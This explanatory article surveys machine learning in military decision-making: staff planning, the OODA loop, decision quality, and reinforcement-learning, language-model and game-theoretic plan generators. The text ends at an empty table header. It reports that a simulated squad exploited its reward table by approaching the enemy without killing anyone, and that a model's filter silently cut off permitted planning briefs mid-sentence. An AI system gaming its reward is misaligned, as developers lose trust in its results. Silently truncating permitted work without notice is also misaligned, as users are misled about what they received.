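# Machine learning in military decision-making: how research tries to improve machine decisions, and what must be shown before machines are given the power to decide

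## Military decisions and the machines that take part in them

In machine learning, programmers supply examples or a practice environment, and the software's behaviour comes from fitting to these instead of from written rules. Armed forces use it, or want to, to choose targets, routes, supply plans and the order in which medics treat the wounded. Researchers are trying to make such choices better or faster than an unaided staff would. Their work also raises a question of authority, because in some uses a person reads the machine's advice and then chooses, while in others the machine acts without human approval. Engineers, lawyers and officers disagree about what evidence should be required before a machine is allowed to do so. Most of what they have published comes from the United States and Britain.

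### How a military decision gets made

Armies sort decisions into three levels. A tactical decision concerns a single fight, such as which company crosses a bridge first. An operational decision concerns a campaign made up of many fights, such as which port to seize and with which divisions. A strategic decision concerns the war as a whole, including whether to fight it, and usually belongs to a government. Authority runs down a chain of command, in which each commander gives orders to the commanders below and answers to the one above. Many Western armies also say they practise mission command, in which the superior states the purpose and leaves much of the method to the subordinate. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* traces this way of delegating decisions to the Prussian reforms of the 19th century.

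Above the smallest units, a commander plans with a staff. *Military Decision-Making Process* (Kuczynski, 2023) describes the US Army's procedure, the military decision-making process, as a systematic way for staffs to set the conditions for a commander's decision. In seven steps, the staff receives a mission, analyses it, develops courses of action (candidate plans), wargames each one against likely enemy responses, compares them, obtains the commander's approval for one, and writes the orders. The commander formally chooses at the approval step, but can hardly approve a plan that the staff never put forward, so a machine that only drafts the options already has some influence on the result.

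Harrell (2026), in *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (LSCO stands for large-scale combat operations), describes how a division, a formation of very roughly 10,000 to 20,000 soldiers, splits this work among three cells that operate at the same time. The first controls the current fight, the second refines the plan for the next one, and the third, a plans cell with nine authorised posts, works on what comes after that. Harrell's example is the US 9th Infantry Division in Normandy in June 1944, which within ten days arrived, passed through another division's lines, crossed a river and attacked a fortified port. Under today's organisation, the first cell would have run the passage of lines while the second finished the orders for the river crossing and the third planned the attacks beyond it. A properly manned plans cell needs about two days for the whole process, and Harrell writes that doing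 all of it every day is not realistic, especially for several courses of action.

Staffs cut steps under that pressure. Harrell reports that in exercises they typically go from drafting a course of action straight to targeting, without a wargame in between. Staffs also miss smaller details. Pitts (2025), in *Planning*, recalls an airborne battalion in Germany whose senior officers had overlooked the order in which the four companies would move along their shared route. A company commander asked about it just after the battalion had finished rehearsing a night attack.

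A checklist could catch an omission like that one without machine learning. Comparing plans is harder to mechanise. The Dupuy Institute's *Military Decision-Making Process (MDMP)* points out that US doctrine has no formal method for estimating combat power, although developing a course of action begins with weighing the two sides' combat power. The doctrine leaves the estimate to judgement, so the designers of a machine that ranks plans have no agreed quantity for it to compute and have to choose one.

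### The decision cycle

The other model that recurs in this field is much simpler. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described combat as a repeating cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (OODA). Orienting means making sense of observations using experience and expectations. Boyd presented the theory mostly in briefings, which Air University Press published as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018).

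On a slide reproduced in Slightly East of New's *Boyd's Big Ideas* (2010), Boyd argued that a side should operate at a faster tempo than its adversary or, better, get inside the adversary's cycle. By the time the slower side has formed a picture of the situation, the faster side has changed the situation, and the picture is out of date. The faster side then looks unpredictable, and the slower side becomes confused. Speed therefore gives an advantage by damaging the opponent's understanding.

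The idea is now used well beyond air combat. *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* says it underpins Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's concept for linking the sensors and weapons of all its services. *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, calls the cycle a popular frame for discussing how AI could speed up militaries, and says it allows easy, surface-level comparisons between rivals.

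There are reasons to doubt that the faster side generally wins. Boyd's slide explains why speed would help but gives no measurements. Deciding is also only part of the delay. Harrell wants the plans cell to issue warning orders early enough for targeting staffs to request effects such as air strikes 72 to 96 hours before execution. A machine that drafted the entire plan in a minute would save the cell's two days of planning but would not shorten the three to four days of lead time for those requests.

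Acting quickly can also do harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, notes that militaries recognise "tactical patience", a deliberate slowing down, as a way to reduce civilian casualties. At the strategic level, decisions may be limited more by understanding than by speed. James Johnson argues in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) that AI cannot reliably replace people in reading the strategic environment, and that the spread of AI will make human involvement more important. The case for speed is probably strongest in the encounters Boyd started from, which last seconds or minutes.

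### Three kinds of machine learning

Older decision aids follow rules that people wrote, whereas a learned system gets its rule from training, so nobody can simply read it. This difference matters more than the one the ICRC draws between the older, deterministic systems, which always return the same output for the same input, and learned systems, which work on probabilities. The ICRC's contrast is a little too neat, since a trained classifier with fixed settings will also normally give the same answer to the same image twice.

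A supervised classifier learns from labelled examples. People collect images, radar returns or other records and mark each one "missile" or "not missile". A training algorithm then adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. The trained classifier outputs a label for each new image, usually with a score between 0 and 1. The ICRC gives the example of a future system that might report to an officer, with 85 per cent confidence, that a vehicle is an enemy tank that poses a threat, and recommend long-range artillery as the best response. A classifier can supply the label "tank" and the 85 per cent score, but the artillery recommendation has to come from another component, with its own assumptions about what the commander wants.

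Reinforcement learning needs no labels. The learner acts in a simulator, which returns a new situation and a number called the reward, say plus one for shooting down an enemy aircraft and minus one for being shot down. Over a very large number of simulated runs, the algorithm adjusts the learner to increase the total reward it can expect. The output is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation the learner can observe. People still write the simulator and the reward, and the policy can be no better than the simulator and reward it was trained on. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that few tactical or operational models, apart from those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated. The simulator is therefore a bigger worry when it has to model how a brigade behaves after a bad night than when it has to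 model an aircraft's flight, because physics gives no model of the brigade's behavior that a simulator can use.

Large language models learn from enormous quantities of text. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a passage, and the algorithm adjusts it to give the correct fragment a higher probability. Developers then train it further on example answers and on ratings of its replies. Because its output is text, the same model can summarise an intelligence report, draft a course of action, or write a command in the format that a drone accepts. Probasco and colleagues describe demonstrations in which companies offered roughly that whole range in one product. They object that nobody can test a tool properly without a defined set of tasks.

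Real systems mix the three. A classifier may label the vehicles on a map, a policy trained in simulation may match weapons to them, and a language model may write up the result for an officer.

### Advice, delegation and the loop

In decision support, a machine informs a person or recommends an option, and the person makes the choice. Probasco and colleagues exclude physical control from this category, such as the terminal guidance of a missile or the steering of a drone swarm. In delegation, a person with authority lets a machine make a defined class of choices without approving each one. In a concept note on human-machine decision-making that the UK government published in May 2024, Jane Walker and Lucy Smeddle treat the arrangements as a continuum from human-only to fully autonomous. They write that a decision's place on the continuum depends on factors such as time, risk, law and trust.

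People in the field usually describe the arrangement by whether the human is in, on or out of the loop, and air defence has examples of all three.

- **In the loop:** a person must start or approve each action. The Patriot, a ground-based missile system, has a semi-automatic mode in which the computer tracks and classifies an incoming object, and an operator must order the launch.
- **On the loop:** a person watches and can stop the machine. In its automatic mode the Patriot engages on its own unless the operator intervenes.
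- **Out of the loop:** no person can intervene in time. Navies mount the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, as a ship's last defence against missiles. In automatic mode it detects, tracks and fires by itself. A missile at twice the speed of sound covers the final two kilometres in about three seconds.

Some analysts would classify the Phalanx as human-on-the-loop because its crew can switch it off. The definition used here is based on how much time the crew has, so the same gun can belong in either category depending on what is coming at it.

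The distinction between advice and delegation can also become less clear while the formal rules stay the same. Holland Michel warns that when one system merges several steps that people used to take separately, the human's role may shrink to approving or rejecting a finished plan.

### From written rules to learned systems

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over the following decade. DARPA planned a demonstration for each service: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, and a battle-management system for the Navy. Much of the work relied on expert systems, programs built on rules that engineers drew from interviews with specialists. These programs worked only in narrow settings, and by the end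 of the 1980s DARPA had shifted much of its attention to faster computers.

A less ambitious tool, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), did better. US planners used it in the 1991 Gulf War to schedule the movement of troops and cargo from bases in the United States and Europe. DART found conflicts in a transport plan and let staff repair them in hours instead of days or weeks. DARPA later said that DART alone had repaid the agency's thirty years of spending on AI. DARPA was judging a programme it had funded, but the problem did suit a computer because the quantities were known, the constraints were explicit and no enemy was trying to mislead the scheduler.

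Deep Green, which DARPA started in the late 2000s, returned to the planning of combat. A commander would sketch options on a digital map, and software would turn the sketches into plans. A simulator would play these plans against possible enemy options to produce a branching set of futures. During the real operation, another component would re-estimate which futures were still likely and warn the staff when events were heading toward a situation they had no plan for. The Army never fielded the complete system. The design depended on a simulator that could distinguish likely futures from unlikely ones, a kind of model that Probasco and colleagues say has rarely been adequately validated.

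None of these programmes relied mainly on learning from data. That changed after 2012, as neural networks (layered mathematical functions with adjustable numbers) began to beat other methods at recognising images and reinforcement learning produced programs that beat the best human Go players. In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to run classifiers on drone video, and language models followed in the 2020s.

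### Who does the research, and what they say they want

DARPA funds outside teams for a few years at a time rather than running its own laboratories. One of its recent programmes, In the Moment, deals with medical triage. The Air Force, Army and Navy each have a research laboratory, and their interests range from combat to office work. For instance, researchers at the Naval Research Laboratory have offered licences for a recommender system meant for decision-makers without data-analysis skills. In 2023 the Pentagon said its overall aim was to help leaders "make better decisions faster, from the boardroom to the battlefield".

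In Britain, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) does this work for the Ministry of Defence. It has published on machine learning with limited data, which matters to militaries because they cannot collect labelled examples from wars they have not fought. Walker and Smeddle call greater human-machine teaming in decisions "inevitable, necessary, and desirable", chiefly because data now arrive faster than people can absorb them.

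NATO's Science and Technology Organization, through which member states pool research, has a team studying how reinforcement learning could support decisions. *Interactive OODA Processes*, a paper in its proceedings, proposes a separate decision cycle for machines that analysts could then combine with the human cycle.

China's People's Liberation Army has its own research institutes, including the Academy of Military Sciences and the National University of Defense Technology. Outsiders learn about their aims mostly from tenders and official plans. Probasco and colleagues cite a call for a model of battalion and company command decisions, along with software for human-machine teaming. This is weak evidence, because a tender shows what a buyer asked for but not whether anyone delivered it. The Chinese policy statement they quote is even weaker evidence of military intent, because it concerns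 emergency management and disaster relief.

Other governments differ mainly in how much they expect from AI. Japan set 2027 as its target for using AI to speed up decisions. A 2020 Australian defence study concluded that AI could not yet handle high-level strategy, but predicted that adversaries who adopted it would still make decisions much faster. The most ambitious goals appear in a Russian statement about "eliminating uncertainty" and removing the human factor altogether. Probasco and colleagues counter with the example of a coin. Tossing it many times can show that it is fair, but not how it will land next. An enemy's next move is partly unpredictable in the same way.

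Speed is the easier of these aims to check, because a staff's work can be timed. In the same sentence, the Pentagon also promises better decisions but does not say what would make a decision better.

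## What makes a military decision good, and how that is measured

Decision quality is how good a choice was given what the decision-maker could know at the time, regardless of how it turned out. A commander who attacks with a three-in-four chance of success may have chosen well even if the attack fails. The psychologist Ward Edwards called a decision a bet and wrote that its evaluation must depend on "the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome" (quoted in Baron and Hershey, 1988, *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*).

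Defence writers do not always separate the quality of a decision from its outcome. In the UK government's concept note, success typically means achieving a desired outcome, and the note mentions an argument for judging people and machines alike "purely based on effect". That would be reasonable over a long run of similar decisions, but judging a single decision this way rewards luck.

People who judge a decision find it hard to ignore its outcome, even when they mean to. Baron and Hershey asked 20 undergraduates to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8 per cent of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although the risk was the same in both versions. Participants who were asked whether outcomes should count said that they should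 not. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment with 692 people and found the bias again (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023). Anyone who grades a military decision should therefore, if possible, not know how the battle ended. The exception is a grader who does not know what the commander knew, because a bad result is then some evidence of bad reasoning.

Speed is only one part of what makes a decision good. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), an American guide that draws on the experience of transport officials, assesses a decision by whether it fits the facts, fits the organisation's values, is practical, and can change when new information arrives. It treats timing as part of practicality, because a perfect plan that arrives late can be a disaster.

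Confidence is a poor sign of a judgement's quality. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports a survey in which 1,894 officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners estimated the chances that statements about world affairs were true. When they put the chance at 90 per cent, the statements were true 57 per cent of the time. About 96 per cent of participants would have scored better by making every estimate less certain. These were quick survey answers, and people may instead be underconfident in considered written work. An earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found too little confidence.

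### Expected utility in war

The standard account of a good choice under uncertainty is expected utility. The decision-maker lists the possible results of each option, gives each result a probability and a number for its value (the utility), multiplies the two and adds up:

expected utility of an option = sum over its results of (probability × utility)

Suppose plan A for seizing a bridge has a 0.7 probability of success and plan B has 0.5. If success has a utility of 100 and failure 0, A's expected utility is 70 and B's is 50. But suppose A commits the whole brigade, so that failure would destroy it, and that outcome has a utility of −100. A's expected utility falls to 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40. B's is still 50, so B is now the better choice, although it is more likely to fail.

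Everything then depends on the −100, and armies have no agreed way to set it. Cantwell's US Army monograph *Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making* (2003) notes that doctrine has no method for determining the "military worth" of an encounter. Cantwell proposes ten steps for deriving this value from the staff's analysis, but the answer still depends on how the commander understands the situation. A commander has to weigh soldiers' lives, civilians' lives, ground and time against each other, without a common unit like the money in which a company can measure most of its results. Experts disagree about the weights, a problem that DARPA's In the Moment programme studies.

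The probabilities cause trouble too, because an enemy chooses a response and the weather does not. According to Haywood (1954), in *Military Decision and Game Theory*, US doctrine had the commander select the course with the greatest promise of success in view of what the enemy was capable of doing against it. Haywood compared this with the theory of games, in which each player chooses while allowing for the other's choice. A standard example is the battle of the Bismarck Sea in 1943, which Bainbridge (2016), in *Battle Strategies in the Bismarck Sea*, retells for schools. Radio intercepts gave the Americans the date, origin and destination of a Japanese convoy, but they did not know its route. In the usual textbook version, the payoff is the number of days on which American aircraft could bomb it:

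| | Convoy takes the northern route | Convoy takes the southern route |
|---|---|---|
| Americans search north first | 2 days | 2 days |
| Americans search south first | 1 day | 3 days |

Searching north guarantees the Americans two days of bombing, while searching south could yield three but might yield only one. The convoy never does better by going south, so a careful Japanese commander goes north and a careful American commander searches there, as the actual commanders did.

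The calculation assumes a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain equals the other's loss. This assumption fits an attack on a convoy better than a war in which escalation would hurt both sides. The calculation also assumes that historians know what the players knew. *Military Decision, Game Theory and Intelligence* recounts how facts that emerged long after Haywood's paper affected the understanding of his historical case. Because the quality of a decision depends on what the commander knew, new evidence about that knowledge can change how the decision is judged, even decades later.

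### Ninety-three attacks on a bridge

Suppose an army tried to find out by experience which of the two plans succeeds more often. One failure of A would be very weak evidence against it, since A fails three times in ten. If the army tried each plan once, the two would have the same result half the time. In another 15 per cent of cases, A would fail and B would succeed, which would wrongly suggest that B is better.

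Statisticians commonly want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power) and at most a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference, in either direction, where none exists. For two success rates, the usual formula gives the number of trials of each plan:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5)]² ÷ (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 93

Here 0.6 is the average of the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for a two-sided significance level of 5 per cent and a power of 80 per cent. The army would have to make 186 attacks, 93 with each plan, on the same sort of bridge against the same sort of enemy. If the plans succeeded with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, it would need about 388 attacks with each.

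The same shortage makes it hard to judge a commander's forecasts. If a general gives a battle a 70 per cent chance of success and loses, the forecast may have been wrong or the general may have been unlucky. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* describes the standard remedy, which is to collect all the battles that generals gave a 70 per cent chance of success and check whether they won about 70 per cent of them. But important events are rare, officials seldom state a probability, and the most important judgements are often secret.

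Simulation avoids this shortage, which is one reason research on machine decisions relies on it so heavily. A simulator can run each attack ten thousand times, but those runs reduce only the error due to chance. Suppose plan A succeeds with probability 0.9 if the enemy's reserve stays put and 0.1 if the reserve has moved to the bridge. The simulator's designers assume that the reserve stays put three times in four, so the average is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. Ten thousand runs will give a figure within about one percentage point of 0.7. If the real enemy moves the reserve half the time, A's true probability of success is 0.5, and A is no better than B. An enemy who has learned of plan A will move the reserve every time, which reduces that probability to 0.1.

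More data could correct the assumption about the reserve, but Probasco and colleagues point out that adversaries hide their rarest and most valuable capabilities.

### Stand-ins for the right answer

A real battle can't be repeated to compare decisions, so evaluators use substitutes they can observe. The most direct is the outcome of a simulation. A bad plan can score well in a simulation if the model of the enemy is wrong or if the people in charge alter the result. In 1942, Japanese officers wargamed their plan for Midway, where Japan went on to lose four carriers. According to one participant's later account, the umpire ruled that American bombers had sunk two carriers, but the admiral directing the game reduced the damage and later put a sunk carrier back into play.

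Another approach is to have a panel of experienced officers grade plans without knowing who or what wrote them or how they turned out. This protects against outcome bias and prejudice for or against machines, but not against a mistake the whole panel shares. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), observe that studies of skilled professionals mostly rely on peers' opinions to identify experts, and a profession can be wrong about who is good. They also report that people become too confident when their evidence is flimsy but repetitive, and then state their conclusions too forcefully. A panel may well give high marks to a fluent plan in which every paragraph rests on the same mistaken report.

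Agreement with doctrine is easier to check, because the rules are already written down. At Chancellorsville in 1863, Robert E. Lee twice divided an army about half the size of the Union force facing it. This broke the rule of concentrating one's forces, but he won. The victory does not prove that he chose well, but a check against doctrine would have lowered his score whatever his reasons. A plan that follows every rule can also attack exactly where an enemy who has read the same manual expects it. Haywood called the US doctrine of his day conservative and proposed using game theory to analyse the risk of departing from it.

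Consistency is a useful measure of decision quality. To test it, an evaluator presents the same case several times with irrelevant details changed, such as place names or the order of the options, and checks whether the choice stays the same. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by Goldberg in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality-test profiles. Goldberg fitted a simple statistical model to each clinician's judgements, and on new cases the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, probably because the models treated similar cases more consistently. But consistency alone does not show that decisions are good, since a machine that recommended a frontal assault in every case would also score perfectly.

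Time taken is the easiest measure to satisfy badly, since a staff can always adopt the first plan anyone suggests.

A plan that does well on several of these measures is less likely to be bad if the measures are independent, but often they will not be. If the same officers wrote the doctrine, advised the simulator's designers and sat on the panel, agreement among the three measures would add little evidence that the plan is good.

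### When deciding faster helps

Deciding faster helps if the situation would get worse during a delay, or if the commander can use the time saved to learn something. It does harm if the commander acts earlier and misses information that would have changed the decision.

In the bridge example, suppose a scout can report after two hours whether the enemy's reserve has moved. The commander would then choose A if the reserve has stayed put and B if it has moved. B succeeds half the time in either case, so the chance of success rises from 0.7 to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8. Suppose also that the enemy is digging in, so each hour of delay lowers the chance of success by two percentage points. A staff needs two hours to write the orders once the commander has chosen, but a machine could write them at once.

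| | Choose without the report | Wait for the report |
|---|---|---|
| Staff writes the orders | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Machine writes the orders | 0.70 | 0.76 |

The machine adds four percentage points in either column. But a commander who uses it to attack immediately has a 0.70 chance, lower than the slow staff's 0.72 when it waited. With these numbers, waiting is better as long as the report takes less than five hours. When a missile will arrive in seconds, no useful report will come in time and delay is fatal, so the faster decision is nearly always better.

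Probasco and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that General Colin Powell made famous, which is to decide with between 40 and 70 per cent of the information. The advice is sensible, but a commander cannot calculate the percentage without knowing how much information exists. Probasco and colleagues also argue that the pace and number of decisions should match the risk involved and the quality of the process and tools behind them. Roth notes in *The Rational Analytical Approach to Decision-Making* that British Army doctrine treats knowing when a decision is needed as a matter of judgement and initiative. A machine scored only on its response time gets no credit for recommending a wait.

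### How well experienced officers decide

A machine improves on a decision only if officers would have done worse without it. The best-known account of how experienced people decide under pressure comes from a 1986 study of fireground commanders by Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco. Most of the commanders considered only one option, though the researchers had expected them to compare two. A commander recognised the type of fire, thought of a plausible action, and imagined carrying it out. The commander went ahead if the action seemed to work, and otherwise modified it or turned to the next most plausible one. Klein called this a recognition-primed decision. Other researchers have since found the same pattern in military command, a finding at odds with the US Army's formal process of comparing several courses of action.

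Kahneman and Klein agree that such intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and the person has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. A review they cite lists test pilots and photo interpreters among the experts who perform well, and intelligence analysts and personnel selectors among those who perform poorly. Kahneman himself selected personnel as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, where he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. He still felt sure after statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value.

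Kahneman and Klein list warfare, along with poker, as an environment that is uncertain but regular enough for skill to develop, because the best moves reliably raise the chance of success. They give no data for the comparison. Even if it is right, a poker player can play thousands of hands in a few months and see each result within minutes, while a division commander may fight a handful of battles in a career, with results that arrive late and have many causes.

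Officers should therefore be good at judgements they practise repeatedly in training with prompt feedback, such as how long a company needs to cross a river or whether a position has a clear field of fire. They should be much worse at predicting how an enemy government will respond to an offensive. In a long study by Philip Tetlock, political experts were no better at long-range forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. An officer can be expert at one of these tasks and a novice at the other, and Kahneman and Klein warn that both professionals and onlookers struggle to tell where that expertise ends.

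Statistical methods have usually matched or outperformed human judgment, at least outside war. In 136 comparisons, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, the statistical method was more accurate in 63, the experts were more accurate in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. Kahneman and Klein expect algorithms to outperform people where the cues are too weak for people to notice or use consistently, and also in highly predictable settings where people make mistakes because their attention lapses.

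Building such an algorithm requires a reliable measure of success, a body of similar cases, confidence in the list of variables, conditions that are unlikely to change, and a benefit that justifies the cost. Scheduling cargo can meet all of these requirements. Choosing a division's plan does not, because there are few similar cases, no agreed measure of success, and an enemy with strong reason to change the conditions.

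## Machines that propose and compare plans

A division's plan does not meet most of those conditions, but researchers are building software to write all or part of such plans. Some train a learner in a combat simulator, some give a language model the staff's documents and ask it for a plan, and some search through the replies an enemy might make. Whichever method they use, someone has to decide what makes a plan good, and several of the failures so far stem from that choice.

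### Learning a plan in a combat simulator

Reinforcement learning starts from a digital copy of the ground, the positions of both sides and a table of rewards. The learner moves almost at random at first, and training adjusts its policy to increase the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Each r is the reward for one action, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. After training in many simulated fights, the policy chooses a route and engagements that can serve as a course of action.

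*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype of this kind for small units, built at the US Army Cyber Institute at West Point. A leader draws the plan in the Tactical Assault Kit, mapping software that American forces already use widely. The positions go to a simulator as messages in a standard military format. The simulator has a three-dimensional model of Razish, a mock village in the Army's desert training area in California, where two simulated squads of about ten soldiers fight with small arms, without vehicles, artillery or aircraft. Corbett ran the system on a single gaming computer costing $4,000 to $5,000 and allowed six hours for an answer, because small units often have only hours to plan.

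AGAMOTTO can play back a plan that the leader has already made. In early tests, the simulated squad followed the route drawn on the map, and the leader could read off movement times and likely engagement ranges. The simulated soldiers cannot take cover in buildings, send scouts ahead or call for artillery, so the playback leaves out much of what a real squad would do.

Finding a new plan went worse. Corbett gave the learner the task of destroying the enemy squad, with these rewards:

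| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Enemy squad destroyed | +5 |
| Friendly squad destroyed | −5 |
| Each enemy soldier killed | +0.45 |
| Each friendly soldier killed | −0.50 |
| A decision that brings the squad closer to the enemy | +0.002 |
| A decision that takes it farther away | −0.0008 |
| Collision with an obstacle | −0.002 |

Training took 3.8 hours with the simulator running at 50 times normal speed. The rewards levelled off at an average of 7.75 per fight, but the squad killed nobody. Corbett then ran four variants, changing one setting in each, and none met the criterion for success. Two of them raised the average reward, to 8.20 and 8.66, but the squad still killed nobody. It made kills only in the variant where Corbett had removed the rewards for individual casualties.

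Corbett concludes that the learner probably settled too early on a solution that was only locally good. The reward table suggests that this solution was to keep approaching the enemy without killing anyone. A squad that kills nobody can earn points only by getting closer, and a fight lasts up to 5,000 steps. If the squad makes one decision per step, it can earn up to 10 points by approaching the whole time, while destroying all ten enemy soldiers is worth 5 + 10 × 0.45 = 9.5. The learner may therefore have acted roughly as the rewards encouraged it to.

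As a remedy, Corbett proposes starting from the leader's own plan instead of random movement. In one such method, the policy learns to imitate recorded actions, each weighted by exp(A/λ), where A is the action's estimated advantage over what the policy would usually do and λ sets how sharply the weights favour better actions. The policy would keep the good parts of the leader's plan and gradually lose the poor ones. Corbett has not tested this yet. If it works, the machine would improve a plan that a person wrote, which is a more modest task than inventing one.

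### Asking a language model

A language model can write a plan without being trained for the particular mission. The staff puts the order, the intelligence reports, a description of the terrain and the commander's guidance into the prompt, often with extracts from doctrine. The method is quick and flexible, but the model doesn't maximise any explicit measure of military success, so a plan can read well without having been checked against the terrain or the enemy.

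An early example was COA-GPT (2024), by the US Army researchers Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich. It turned a mission description into courses of action, which the researchers scored in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. Winning such a game is weak evidence that a model can handle a real staff's paperwork. The Pentagon has since moved on to larger prototypes. According to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), its Defense Innovation Unit chose a team including Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril for Thunderforge, a system meant to draft operations plans and orders and to wargame courses of action automatically.

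*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tests mission analysis, in which a staff works out what its orders require before anyone proposes a course of action. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises with real geography and governments, each as a packet of ten to twelve documents. In one packet, the United States declares a no-fly zone over the Cuban coast to protect civilians. A separate instruction to plan for regime change waits on a decision by the national leadership. A good analysis keeps the two apart, because mixing them would support the Cuban government's claim that protecting civilians is a pretext for invasion.

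The experts also wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements. Most describe something the brief should contain and are worth 2, 5 or 9 points. The rest describe a particular mistake, such as treating a moderately confident judgement as a confirmed fact, and cost 5 or 9 points. The score is

S = (points earned − points lost for mistakes) ÷ points available

A brief that earns 400 of 700 points and makes two 9-point mistakes scores (400 − 18) ÷ 700, or about 0.55.

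Twenty models wrote at least three briefs for each crisis, with a limit of 3,000 words. Muse Spark 1.3 did best, getting 62 per cent of the requirements right and scoring 0.57. The weakest of the sixteen models in the main comparison scored 0.30. With only ten crises, each score is uncertain by about 0.08 in either direction, so the ranking of models with similar scores is unreliable.

The models met 58 per cent of the positive requirements when a single document stated the answer, 49 per cent when they had to combine several facts, and 33 per cent when they had to infer something that no document contained. They were much better at listing constraints (72 per cent) than at identifying what information the commander would need before deciding (31 per cent). Giving the models more computation for reasoning changed their scores by at most 0.08, and sometimes lowered them.

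About six in ten failures were plain omissions, and under 2 per cent involved wrong or unsupported content. One packet listed seven partner governments in a table. Claude Opus 5 cited the table three times but wrote only of "willing regional partners". The phrase is true but would not help an officer who has to arrange access with each of the seven. A reader can notice this kind of gap only by going back to the packet, which the model was supposed to save them from reading. Each brief also contained three to five of the listed mistakes, about two of them from the 9-point class.

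Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues have no human score to compare with the 62 per cent. A planning team needs a week or more to write such a brief, and the researchers used the experts' time on the requirements instead. A real staff under pressure might do worse than the best model. The grading also has limits. A language model graded the briefs without seeing the packets, and four qualified planners checked a sample of 190 verdicts. The planners split two against two on 26 of them. On the rest, the model agreed with the majority 78 per cent of the time. Agreement on the listed mistakes was weaker, both among the planners and between them and the model.

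Three of the four people who wrote *MA-Bench* work for Scale AI, a member of the Thunderforge team. A company that sells planning software gains from a test that shows how much work remains, and perhaps from setting the standard rivals must meet. But the results don't make the technology look good, and anyone can check them because the packets, requirements, briefs and verdicts are public.

Claude Fable 5.1's content filter cut off every brief the model wrote on one crisis and four out of five on another, mid-sentence and without a refusal message. Before relying on a commercial model, a military staff would need to know which subjects trigger its filter.

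### Searching against a modelled enemy

Game-theoretic search accounts for the enemy's reply when choosing a plan. The software generates friendly and enemy plans, scores the pairings, and picks the friendly plan with the best worst-case score. In the earlier bridge example, plan A had a 0.9 probability of success if the enemy's reserve stayed put and 0.1 if it moved, while plan B had a 0.5 probability either way. A's worst case is 0.1 and B's is 0.5, so the search picks B. If the software never generates the enemy plan in which the reserve moves, it will rate A at 0.9 and pick A.

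The search therefore depends on how well the software models the enemy, as well as on the score. The amount of computation also grows quickly. A thousand plans on each side make a million pairings, so a practical system can test only a sample of them.

Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, offer a small benchmark for this approach, with 50 artificial scenarios of five types, from attacks on air defences to humanitarian evacuations. A plan is a structured list of actions, and its quality is 0.5 × effectiveness − 0.3 × cost − 0.2 × risk. They held one friendly plan fixed, drew random enemy plans and kept the one with the highest quality. The friendly side's advantage, where 0.5 means the two plans are equally good, fell from 0.516 against a single random enemy plan to 0.485 against the best of eight and 0.479 against the best of sixteen.

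Some fall was almost certain. The formula rates each plan by itself, so the enemy's "response" is just the best of eight random plans, which will usually score higher than a single plan. A real opponent would look for a reply that exploits a weakness in the particular plan it faces.

The second experiment is closer to how a staff works. Five software proposers, with roles such as manoeuvre, intelligence and supply, each drafted a plan. Simulated opponents produced four replies to each draft, and an adjudicator revised the two best drafts to address the strongest criticism. The friendly advantage was 0.509, compared with 0.490 for the fixed plan when the enemy also had four replies. But the revisions reduced the pressure from the enemy's best reply by only 0.002, with a confidence interval that included zero, so there is no good evidence that they made the plans harder to beat.

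All of the plans came from random sampling. The evaluation used no language model, no officer graded anything, and Vidra and colleagues say they have not built an operational planner. They also report that a setting meant to change how a scenario was framed had no effect, because the software stored it but never used it. Their test for sensitivity to framing therefore returned exactly zero, which someone who saw only the scores could have mistaken for consistency.

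### Software against battle managers

The US Air Force has published the best-known comparisons between planning software and serving personnel. In its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), companies spend about two weeks in Las Vegas writing software for one narrow task. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces from radar and data screens, try it in simulated combat. A later experiment, MASH, combined three of these tasks.

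| Experiment | Task | Reported speed | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
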